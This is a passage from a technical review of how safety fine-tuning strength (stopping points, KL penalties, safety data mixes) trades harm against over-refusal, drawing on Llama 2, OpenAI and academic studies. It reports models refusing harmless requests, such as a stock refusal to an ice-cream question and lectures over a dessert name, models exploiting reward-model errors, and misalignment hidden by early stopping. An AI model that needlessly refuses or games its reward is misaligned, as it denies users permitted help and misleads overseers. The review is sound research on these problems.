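$$\hat d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \delta,$$

where $\hat d$ is the measured loss of alignment and SE its standard error. This is a non-inferiority test, and medical trials use the same logic to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. With $\delta = 0.5$, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base fails clearly, because the left side is about 3.1. Here a smaller test makes approval harder.

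The significance rule has the same weakness for over-refusal. Qwen3-8B refused 5 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts (2%) before training and 13 (5.2%) at epoch 4 of the run with harmless data. A test that treats the two sets of responses as independent gives a p-value of about 0.055, so over-refusal would count as unchanged under the rule even though it had more than doubled.

Searching backward through the checkpoints adds to the problem, because each test is another chance for a misaligned checkpoint to pass by luck. If a test detects misalignment 80% of the time and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of three misaligned checkpoints passes is 49%. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the real chance is lower, but the bias remains.

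Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping early had mostly hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B, one of the models that had passed the ordinary test. They gave early-stopped models system prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour, such as instructions to be malicious. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure-code control. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better. When told to be evil, its early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, much closer to the control's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%.

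### Thresholds set in advance

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure to train a robotics model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The model learns to hold still instead of completing a prohibited task, while keeping its skill at other tasks. Each run lasts 300 steps.

A checkpoint qualifies if the robot completes the prohibited task in at most 10% of calibration trials and its success on permitted tasks has dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. Of these, the researchers keep the checkpoint with the highest success on permitted tasks, choosing the earlier one if there is a tie. They then evaluate it from starting positions they didn't use to choose it, so that a lucky calibration score doesn't carry over into the reported result.

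Liu and colleagues also compared checkpoints at steps 100, 200 and 300 to see how the outcomes develop. In this test, the original model begins the prohibited task and the newly trained model takes over partway through. The table gives results for two groups of tasks, one about objects' positions and one about their identities.

| Outcome | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position tasks: prohibited task prevented | 24.7% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
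| Position tasks: permitted tasks completed | 85.0% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| Object tasks: prohibited task prevented | 4.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Object tasks: permitted tasks completed | 89.2% | 86.7% | 93.6% |

At step 100 the robot has lost some of its skill and gained little safety, but both improve with further training, so the last checkpoint is a better choice here than an early one. The experiment used only one training seed, so it can't show how often other runs would follow the same pattern.

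The selection rule still allowed a serious failure. One of the chosen models completed its prohibited task, placing a bowl on a plate, in 27.5% of the trials where it took over midway. The calibration trials used for selection had all started from the beginning of the task, where the chosen models did well, so they did not test takeovers.

The two tests gave very different results in a variant of the training, in which Liu and colleagues taught the robot to hold still only in the moments before it closed its gripper. The same selection rule produced models that stopped at the start of a task, but after a takeover these models completed the prohibited task in 98.7% to 100% of trials.

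Calibration also used only ten starting positions per task. Even if it had included takeovers, a model with a true failure rate of 27.5% would have had about a 19% chance of failing at most once in ten trials and so qualifying. There is little excuse for such a small sample with a language model, since each trial takes only one response. A language model's calibration set should include jailbreaks as well as plain requests, for the same reason that the robot's should have included takeovers.

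If a developer had required an unsafe-response rate of at most 5% and over-refusal of at most 10% in the political experiment, training on refusals alone would have failed on over-refusal at both epoch 4 and epoch 12, and the run with harmless data would have failed on unsafe responses at epoch 12. When no checkpoint meets the limits, Liu and colleagues still keep one, which makes sense when comparing methods. A developer about to release a model can instead treat failure at every checkpoint as a sign that the data have to change, because choosing a different stopping point won't fix the problem.

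## Theory and experiments on regularization strength

Stopping early limits how far training moves a model. A developer can also penalize that movement, and the weight on the penalty is the regularization strength $\beta$. In theory, weakening the penalty past a certain point makes the model refuse many more harmless requests but almost no additional harmful ones. Experiments support parts of this theory, but few measure safety, and none of the sweeps over $\beta$ described here reports an over-refusal rate.

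### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The penalty grows as the model shifts toward responses that the starting model would rarely have given. The best possible model is

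$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. As Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, set out, $J(\pi)$ equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

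The optimum depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through their ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A value such as $\beta=0.1$ therefore means little unless the paper also gives the scale of its rewards. DPO's loss comes from the same formula, with the reward inferred from the preference pairs, so $\beta$ has the same role in DPO.

The formula becomes simpler if all refusals of a prompt earn one reward and all answers another. Let $\Delta$ be the extra reward for refusing, $p_0$ the starting model's refusal probability and $p$ the trained model's. Then

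$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

### A worked example

This example uses two invented prompts. The first sounds alarming but is harmless. The starting model refuses it 5% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly gives refusal 1 extra unit of reward. The second is harmful. The starting model refuses it half the time, and the reward model gives refusal 3 extra units. The table shows the refusal rates at the optimum and the KL divergence from the starting model in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

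| $\beta$ | Harmless prompt refused | Harmful prompt refused | KL, harmless prompt | KL, harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 28.0% | 99.8% | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 74.2% | over 99.9% | 1.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2.99 | 0.69 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 raises refusal of the harmful prompt by about 5 points and refusal of the harmless prompt by about 62 points. At $\beta=1$ the model already refuses the harmful prompt nearly every time, so that rate can rise only slightly, while the rate for the harmless prompt can still rise a lot. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would conclude that any $\beta$ below 1 works about equally well.

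The model refuses the harmless prompt more than half the time when $\beta$ falls below $\Delta/\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$, which here is $1/\ln 19\approx 0.34$. A larger reward error or a higher starting refusal rate raises this threshold, so a $\beta$ that is safe for one model can be too low for another.

The over-refusal comes from the error in the reward, which a low $\beta$ amplifies. If the reward model had correctly given 1 extra unit for answering, training would have cut refusals of the harmless prompt from 5% to 1.9% at $\beta=1$ and to 0.1% at $\beta=0.25$, so a weak penalty would have helped. Reward models are least reliable on prompts that look harmful but aren't, so the mistaken reward seems more realistic.

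The formula describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. It also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change on one can carry over to others.

### Why a penalty can act like early stopping

Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After $s$ steps without a penalty, the model is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{\eta s r}$, which is the penalized optimum for $\beta=1/(\eta s)$. With $\eta=0.1$, stopping after 10 steps gives the same model as training to the end with $\beta=1$, and stopping after 40 steps matches $\beta=0.25$. An unpenalized run would pass through every row of the table above. Real training changes weights rather than changing probabilities directly, so the match can only be approximate.

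An early experiment found something close to it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a model is pushed too hard toward an imperfect reward. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized language models against those, and checked the results with the gold model.

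With $d$ as the square root of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the gold reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls, because the model has begun to exploit the smaller reward model's mistakes.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against distance, so they compare it to early stopping. At a given distance, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version, so even the runs with no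 KL penalty ($\beta=0$) were partly constrained.

If the same held for safety fine-tuning, a stronger penalty and a shorter run would offer the same trade-offs between harm and over-refusal. That is an extrapolation, since the gold model scored responses to general instructions and the study didn't measure refusal. Researchers could test this directly by training with several penalty strengths, saving checkpoints from each run, and plotting refusal of harmful prompts against refusal of harmless ones. If the points from all the runs fell on one curve, the choice between a penalty and a stopping rule would be mainly a matter of convenience.

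### KL distance as the dose received

KL distance would put examples, steps, learning rate and $\beta$ on a single scale if it measured the dose a model actually received, but Gao and colleagues recommend it only for comparisons within one optimization method. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The KL distance for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, or about 1.8 nats for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ both to improve the reward and to over-optimize it. Some changes to a model can add KL distance without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot.

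KL distance predicts forgetting better in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and tested it on six general benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks with much less forgetting, even without an explicit KL penalty. Across methods and settings, forgetting followed the KL distance from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this distance explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

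Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly on a small image classifier. For each image of a digit, any label of the same parity counted as correct, so many different models could be perfectly accurate. KL distance explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. They then calculated which correct labels would move the classifier least, and trained a model on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. It forgot even less than the model trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that the distance matters more than the algorithm, at least in a classifier this simple.

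In two smaller language models, Chen and colleagues found only a moderate relation, with a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variance. They trained models on instruction following (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, which included two safety datasets. Supervised training used either the starting model's own correct responses or those of a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell below gives the drop in percentage points, then the KL distance.

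| Task and model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, own responses | Supervised, larger model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.6, 2.6 | 6.9, 52.4 | 26.2, 61.1 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6, 1.5 | 3.0, 25.0 | 6.2, 47.8 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3, 4.1 | 34.6, 39.3 | 28.9, 48.4 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5, 0.4 | 14.0, 3.0 | 11.9, 9.2 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-1B | −0.6, 70.6 | 25.3, 796.7 | 24.2, 1,254.7 |
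| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.9, 34.9 | 19.5, 896.1 | 29.5, 846.6 |

The scale of KL differs between tasks. Llama-3.2-1B moved 70.6 nats on the arithmetic puzzles under reinforcement learning and lost nothing, but it moved only 39.3 nats on the exam questions with its own responses and lost 34.6 points. Response length may explain part of this, because KL distance is summed over a response's tokens.

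Within each task the correlation is much stronger, at about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for each of the other two, as calculated from these figures. The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to from the headline numbers. But each task has only six trained models, and most of the pattern comes from the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training. Among the supervised models, those that moved further often forgot less.

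This makes KL distance useful for predicting capability loss within a single recipe. A developer could measure capability and KL at a few doses, then use the relation between them to estimate capability loss at doses in between. A limit such as "stay below 5 nats" wouldn't transfer to another dataset, and the developer would still need to test the final model's capabilities, whatever its KL.

The size of the measured change also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues measure $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, while the two studies of forgetting measure $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which grows very large when the model stops giving responses it used to give. In the worked example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 raises the divergence on the harmful prompt from 0.50 to 0.69 nats in the first direction and from about 0.86 to 5.3 nats in the second.

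The choice of prompts matters just as much in safety fine-tuning, because some of the change in the model is intended. KL on harmful prompts mostly reflects refusals the developer wanted, so KL on harmless prompts is a better warning of over-refusal. In the example, KL on harmless prompts rises from 0.04 to 1.66 nats (in the first direction) over the same range of $\beta$. Neither study of forgetting tested whether KL predicts over-refusal, so this is only a reason to report KL separately for the two kinds of prompt.

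### Low KL without a strong penalty

A model that stays close to its starting point tends to forget less, but the penalty may not be what keeps it close. Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with the penalty ($\beta=0.05$) and without it ($\beta=0$). The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in every case except the Llama models trained on instruction following. They conclude that the penalty doesn't explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

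The optimum formula suggests that the experiment compares a very weak penalty with none, so it can't show what a strong one would do. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so at $\beta=0.05$ the best model's odds of a correct answer are about 485 million ($e^{20}$) times the starting model's. A model that started out right once in a million tries would end up right more than 99% of the time.

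Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training responses. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it has just produced, so each update mostly changes the likelihood of things it already does. Supervised training worked nearly as well when the model generated fresh responses at the start of every epoch. Responses generated once, before training, did not prevent severe forgetting.

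This matters for reading safety studies because the tuple of six numbers has no entry for who wrote the responses. Bianchi and colleagues used refusals from GPT-3.5-turbo, while López-Ávila and colleagues used refusals that their own model generated before training. The evidence on forgetting suggests that neither source would offer much protection. Generating new refusals in each epoch might allow a larger dose for the same loss of capability, though the experiments on forgetting didn't involve teaching refusal.

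### A sweep that installs safer behaviour

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of what can happen without a KL penalty. In its method, the model generates 16 responses to each prompt and is then trained, with a KL penalty, on the response that a reward model scores highest. The prompts included ordinary questions and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The reward model was trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

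Mukobi and colleagues report that a model trained with a KL coefficient of zero, when asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, replied that the conversation could not continue because the user's content violated community standards. The model gave the same reply or a close variant to just about every prompt meant to provoke harm and to some other prompts. They present the ice cream reply as an example and give no rate of over-refusal. The theory predicts something like this for provocative prompts, because as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, which may well be a stock refusal. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why the refusal spread to the ice cream question.

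The researchers measured how similar the model's responses to different prompts had become. Without a penalty, LLaMA-7B earned the highest rewards, but its responses were very similar. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, it earned slightly less, and its responses stayed almost as varied as before training. They then tested coefficients from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds. A model that had already learned to follow instructions combined high reward with varied responses over a wider range of coefficients than the base model did. The right $\beta$ thus depends on the starting model, as the threshold formula also implies.

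GPT-4 rated the responses at different coefficients for relevance, bias, exploitation of the reward and avoidance of harmful content. A wide range of coefficients did well on average, and only the extremes did badly. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which value was best.

Mukobi and colleagues' PPO runs show how practice can depart from theory. At the optimum, weakening the penalty cannot lower the average reward. In training, the reward rose from −2.86 with no penalty to −1.85 at a coefficient of 0.2, then fell to −2.13 at 0.4. Only the fall matches the theory, and they attribute the rise to unstable training at low coefficients. A sweep of only the unstable range would make it look as if a stronger penalty strengthens the treatment, when the penalty was only making training stable enough to work.

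### Why the effect reverses when safety needs protecting

The optimum formula shows how large the difference between installing and protecting safety can be. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmful requests and training adds 2 units of reward for refusal. At the optimum, it refuses 74% with $\beta=0.5$ but only 12.5% with $\beta=2$, because the stronger anchor prevents most of the increase.

Suppose a model already refuses 95% of harmful requests, and training for some other purpose gives compliance 2 units more reward than refusal. The model still refuses 87.5% of these requests with $\beta=2$, but only 26% with $\beta=0.5$. Regularization preserves the model's existing refusals in this case, so weakening it lowers the effective dose of safety training.

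In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) tested the most extreme form of the protecting case. They fine-tuned safety-trained models for 20 epochs on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, all from the HEx-PHI benchmark. The loss was $\alpha$ times the ordinary supervised loss plus $\beta$ times a KL penalty, and they set each weight to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The table gives the share of harmful responses to HEx-PHI prompts.

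| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Task weight 0.1, KL weight 0.9 | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Task weight 0.9, KL weight 0.1 | over 89% | over 89% |

Between these extremes, the share of harmful responses fell steadily as the KL weight rose and the task weight fell.

The shape of this result follows from the loss. Goel and colleagues compute the penalty as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. With that direction, the best model is a weighted average of the training data and the starting model,

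$$\pi^*=\frac{\alpha\,\pi_{\text{data}}+\beta\,\pi_0}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If we treat each response as a single choice between harmful and safe, the formula predicts 15–18% harmful responses at the strong setting and about 91% at the weak one. The first prediction is too high and the second looks about right, which is reasonable for such a crude calculation. Unlike the exponential formula, the average changes gradually with the weights and doesn't involve a reward scale, so a $\beta$ from one kind of loss can't be used in the other.

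At the strongest setting, the models hardly changed. That is ideal when the training data are entirely harmful, because there is nothing worth learning. The grid doesn't include usefulness or over-refusal, so it can't show how much the same setting would hurt performance on a worthwhile task. The test also seems to reuse the training prompts, since the benchmark has 300 prompts and the training set has 300 examples from it.

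### Anchors that vary by batch or by prompt

Goel and colleagues propose varying the weights during training. A classifier or a judge model gives each batch a risk score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, the KL weight is set to $0.1+0.8\,s_t$, and the task weight is the remainder. The KL term therefore anchors the model more strongly on riskier batches. When every batch is risky, this method is almost identical to using a strong fixed KL weight. On the purely harmful data, the two models in the table gave harmful responses 9.1% and 6.7% of the time with this method, about the same as with the strongest fixed setting.

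They also trained on useful data from GSM8K. The next table gives GSM8K accuracy and then the share of harmful responses before this training, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with the adaptive weights.

| Model | Accuracy: before, ordinary, adaptive | Harmful: before, ordinary, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.7%, 65.8%, 69.6% | 1.4%, 29.0%, 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4%, 73.6%, 77.2% | 0.3%, 12.3%, 2.7% |
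| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6%, 62.8%, 65.5% | 5.0%, 10.7%, 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2%, 74.1%, 78.5% | 4.1%, 14.3%, 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7%, 66.6%, 70.2% | 8.7%, 14.0%, 13.3% |

The adaptive anchor improved both outcomes for every model, but four of the five models were better at mathematics before training than after either kind of fine-tuning. When training makes a model worse at the task it is being trained on, anything that limits how much the model changes will help. A task that the models needed to learn would be a harder test.

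Mixtures of Alpaca instructions with 1% to 9% harmful examples come closer to such a test. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave harmful responses to 63–95% of HEx-PHI prompts, compared with 1–9% under the adaptive anchor. Averaged over the mixtures, the win rate on ordinary instructions changed by between −4 and +1 percentage points, depending on the model, so the protection was large relative to any loss of usefulness. Goel and colleagues also tested constrained fine-tuning, an existing method that uses fixed settings to hold the model close to its starting point, most tightly on the first few tokens of each response. On the same mixtures, models trained this way gave harmful responses to 3–12% of prompts. Their average win rate was within about 1 point of the adaptive method's for four of the five models, and about 4 points lower for the fifth. Most of the protection therefore didn't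 require adapting to risk, although Goel and colleagues argue that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from objectives that don't adapt. The two methods also use different forms of penalty, so even the remaining gap may not come from adapting alone.

Another approach applies the penalty only to chosen prompts. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which stood in for any behaviour that a developer wants in one narrow setting. They tried to keep the resulting misalignment from spreading to other subjects, and compared several ways of using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses to do so.

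Mixing the examples into the training data did not help, and slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better balance between alignment and task performance, as did DPO with pairs of aligned and misaligned responses. Every method still lowered task performance somewhat in exchange for alignment. Longer training with the KL penalty improved the balance further, so the result again depends on the number of training steps.

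A reader of the study was surprised by the gap between mixing and the KL penalty. The reader pointed out that if the starting model had written the examples, applying a KL penalty to them should act much like raising their share of the mix. One possible reason is that an ordinary training example gives the model a single correct next token at each position, while the KL penalty gives it the starting model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A few hundred ordinary examples are easy to memorize, but the same examples carry much more information when they include those probabilities. Azarbal and colleagues found that models overfitted to the mixed-in examples, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

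The advantage was less clear in their second experiment. They trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using data in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model became better at mathematics but also more inclined to agree with users who were wrong. To prevent this, the researchers used examples of the assistant correcting users about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples looked promising, but removing the part of each update that conflicted with them worked better. The experiment used six seeds, and the confidence intervals were wide.

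The subject of the anchored examples also limited what they could protect. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject. A developer who anchors a model on refusals of weapons requests may therefore keep those refusals but lose refusals of fraud requests, however large $\beta$ is.

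## What developers have reported about dose in their own models

Most of the experiments described so far used public data and open models small enough for a university to train. Developers have run a few similar experiments with much larger amounts of ordinary training data and with safety examples written to follow a company policy. The results that Meta and OpenAI published in 2023 and 2024 mostly agree with the academic ones. More safety data made the models safer but also worsened their responses, mainly to harmless prompts that look harmful. In OpenAI's experiments, the balance between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer mattered more than the total number of safety prompts.

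### Llama 2, with up to 100,000 safety examples

In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained six versions of Meta's model for two epochs each. Every version used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Adding the full safety set increased the number of training steps by only about 11%, so the versions differed mainly in the number of safety examples and their share of the mix, which rose from 0% to 10%. The researchers describe this as a change to the RLHF stage, but the recipe they refer to is the one for supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning these versions received, if any.

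Meta scored the responses to its own test prompts with two of its own reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the worst responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed constant. Touvron and colleagues suspect that the model already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline.

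They then counted false refusals with a classifier trained for the purpose. On the helpfulness test set, false refusals rose from 1 to 8 among roughly 16,000 prompts (0.006% to 0.05%). On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. This increase of about 25 prompts is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

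These counts help explain why the helpfulness score didn't change. The test set contained almost no prompts that could reveal over-refusal. Even if each of the eight refusals had lowered a response's score from 1 to 0, the average over 16,000 prompts would have fallen by only 0.0005.

Touvron and colleagues also print all six versions' responses to a few prompts, with reward-model scores between 0 and 1. Two of the prompts are harmless. In one, the user asks the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, then invites her out for a slice. In the other, the user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like.

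| Safety examples | Mix ratio | Pizza: safety, helpfulness | Dessert: safety, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.58, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.18 |
| about 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.63, 0.92 | 0.47, 0.18 |
| about 10,000 | 1.1% | 0.62, 0.83 | 0.73, 0.14 |
| about 25,000 | 2.7% | 0.74, 0.91 | 0.83, 0.11 |
| about 50,000 | 5.3% | 0.44, 0.81 | 0.89, 0.09 |
| about 100,000 | 10% | 0.70, 0.04 | 0.92, 0.07 |

The model's replies accepted the pizza invitation in character with up to 50,000 safety examples, but with 100,000 the reply declined and lectured the user about the word "abomination". None of the replies to the dessert question identified the dessert correctly (the first described it as a spicy Thai dish), but from 25,000 examples on, they warned the user about inappropriate language or behaviour. The safety score for that question rose from 0.53 to 0.92 even though the warnings were needless. A safety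 reward model that scores needless caution highly can't show when adding safety data stops helping.

A third prompt asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. When the number of safety examples increased from 10,000 to 25,000, the safety score rose from 0.18 to 0.91 and the helpfulness score fell from 0.66 to 0.48. Each score is for a single response, so the exact dose at which the behaviour changed could be due to chance.

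Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting supervised safety demonstrations after a few thousand and switched to reinforcement learning, because the model's safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's. They also noticed that models needed fewer safety examples when their pretraining data had been filtered less aggressively. This may be because a model trained on more harmful text learns more easily what to decline, but that is only a guess.

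### Llama 3 and the effect of model size

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers looked at how the best mix of safety and helpfulness data depends on model size. They plotted two rates for models trained on different mixes. The violation rate is how often a model's responses to adversarial prompts break Meta's safety policy, and the false-refusal rate is how often the model fails to help with borderline prompts. The best mixes lie closest to the corner of the plot where both rates are zero. Changing the share of safety data usually lowers one rate and raises the other, but a model that is better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones can have lower rates of both.

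The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe. It also had a worse balance between the two rates, which the researchers attribute to the larger model's greater ability to distinguish adversarial prompts from borderline ones.

A simple calculation shows how this one difference could produce both results. Suppose a model assigns each prompt a score for apparent harm and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Borderline prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adversarial prompts have the same distribution with mean $d$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

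$$\text{violation rate}=\Phi(t-d),\qquad \text{false-refusal rate}=1-\Phi(t).$$

To keep violations at 5%, a model with $d=2$ needs a threshold of 0.36 and refuses 36% of borderline prompts. A model with $d=3$ can use a threshold of 1.36 and refuses only 9%. If safety data works by lowering the threshold, the first model needs more of it and still over-refuses more. (The values of $d$ are invented.)

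In the experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, by contrast, the larger Llama 3.1 model was the first to over-refuse, though this may be because it was trained with a higher learning rate.

Meta used different safety mixes for different model sizes in DPO as well. The released 8B and 70B models therefore differ in both size and safety dose, so comparing their refusal rates can't isolate the effect of size.

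The text gives no proportions for any of the mixes, so another developer can use the direction of the result but not copy the recipe. The same is true of the statement that "extensive ablations" (experiments that change one part of the recipe at a time) showed that the quality of safety data matters more than its quantity. For languages other than English, the researchers added adversarial and borderline examples in rounds while monitoring both rates. The dose therefore depended on the test results, but the text doesn't give the rates at which they stopped.

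### Two ways to change the dose in reinforcement learning

OpenAI tested dose in a different kind of training, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). A language model checked whether short statements about each response were true, such as that it contains an apology or judgmental language. OpenAI added a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary helpfulness reward. For each prompt, a written policy determined whether the model being trained should refuse, answer, or decline with sympathy, as it should when a user asks about methods of self-harm.

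The training set had 5,871 safety-related prompts. Humans labeled 2,679 as prompts to refuse, 2,679 as prompts to answer and 513 as prompts that called for a sympathetic refusal. The dose experiments used a medium-sized model trained with roughly 0.5% of the compute of the team's largest model, which was comparable in size to GPT-4.

In the first experiment, Mu and colleagues varied the percentage of these safety prompts used in reinforcement learning. Using more of them generally made the model safer and slightly increased over-refusal. The style of its refusals improved most.

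In the second experiment, the developers varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer. Ratios that made the model safer also made it refuse more harmless requests.

A likely reason for the clearer trade-off is that the first experiment strengthens two opposing lessons together, while the second strengthens one at the expense of the other. Consider a group of prompts that the model can't tell apart. Refusing earns $a$ more reward than answering on the prompts it should refuse, and $c$ less on those it should answer. If the share of prompts to refuse is $\rho$, the average gain from refusing is

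$$G=\rho a-(1-\rho)c.$$

With $a=c=1$, equal numbers of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer give $G=0$, so there is no overall push in either direction. A 3:1 ratio of prompts to refuse to prompts to answer gives $G=0.5$, and a 1:3 ratio gives $G=-0.5$. $G$ stays the same whether the model sees 10% or 100% of the prompts, and only the amount of training on them changes.

The calculation doesn't explain why over-refusal rose slightly in the first experiment. Labelling errors may have contributed. An automatic system decided which rules applied to each prompt, and human annotators disagreed with about one in ten of its decisions to refuse. More training on those prompts would teach the model to refuse some requests it should answer.

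In another experiment, Mu and colleagues varied the strength of the reward by replacing the fitted weights in the rule-based reward with hand-set ones at two scales, one ten times the other. The larger scale acts somewhat like a weaker KL penalty, but only for the rule-based part of the reward. Hand-set weights generally caused more over-refusal than fitted ones, though they could also make the model safer. At the larger scale, the model was about as safe as one trained on human safety labels and over-refused much less.

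### How 1% of the data made a model refuse everything

Mu and colleagues also trained that comparison model, which learned from human rankings of responses to the same safety prompts. The rankings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. On the first attempt, the resulting language model refused every test prompt it should have answered, and so got a perfect safety score.

The cause was an imbalance in the rankings. For prompts that the model should answer, only a third of the data included a refusal as a low-ranked response. Across the whole safety set, refusals were ranked as good three times as often as they were ranked as bad, so the reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team corrected this by replacing one of the weaker responses to each prompt that the model should answer with a refusal from a list of about 50. In later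 tests by human evaluators, the largest model trained on corrected data avoided over-refusal on 84.7% of the harmless prompts.

The correction replaced existing responses, so the amount of safety data stayed essentially the same. Reporting only the 1% share would not distinguish the two attempts.

In Mu and colleagues' experiments, changing the balance reduced one kind of error but increased the other, whereas using only 518 human-labelled responses made the model slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal. They think this was too little data to teach the reward model where refusal should end.

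### What developers disclosed in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gave specific amounts for a related treatment, midtraining, which is a stage between general pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems that choose the aligned action in fictional scenarios. A second copy received the same amount of text about systems that choose the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training with no safety data.

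On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chat tests, the two midtrained models scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the third. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

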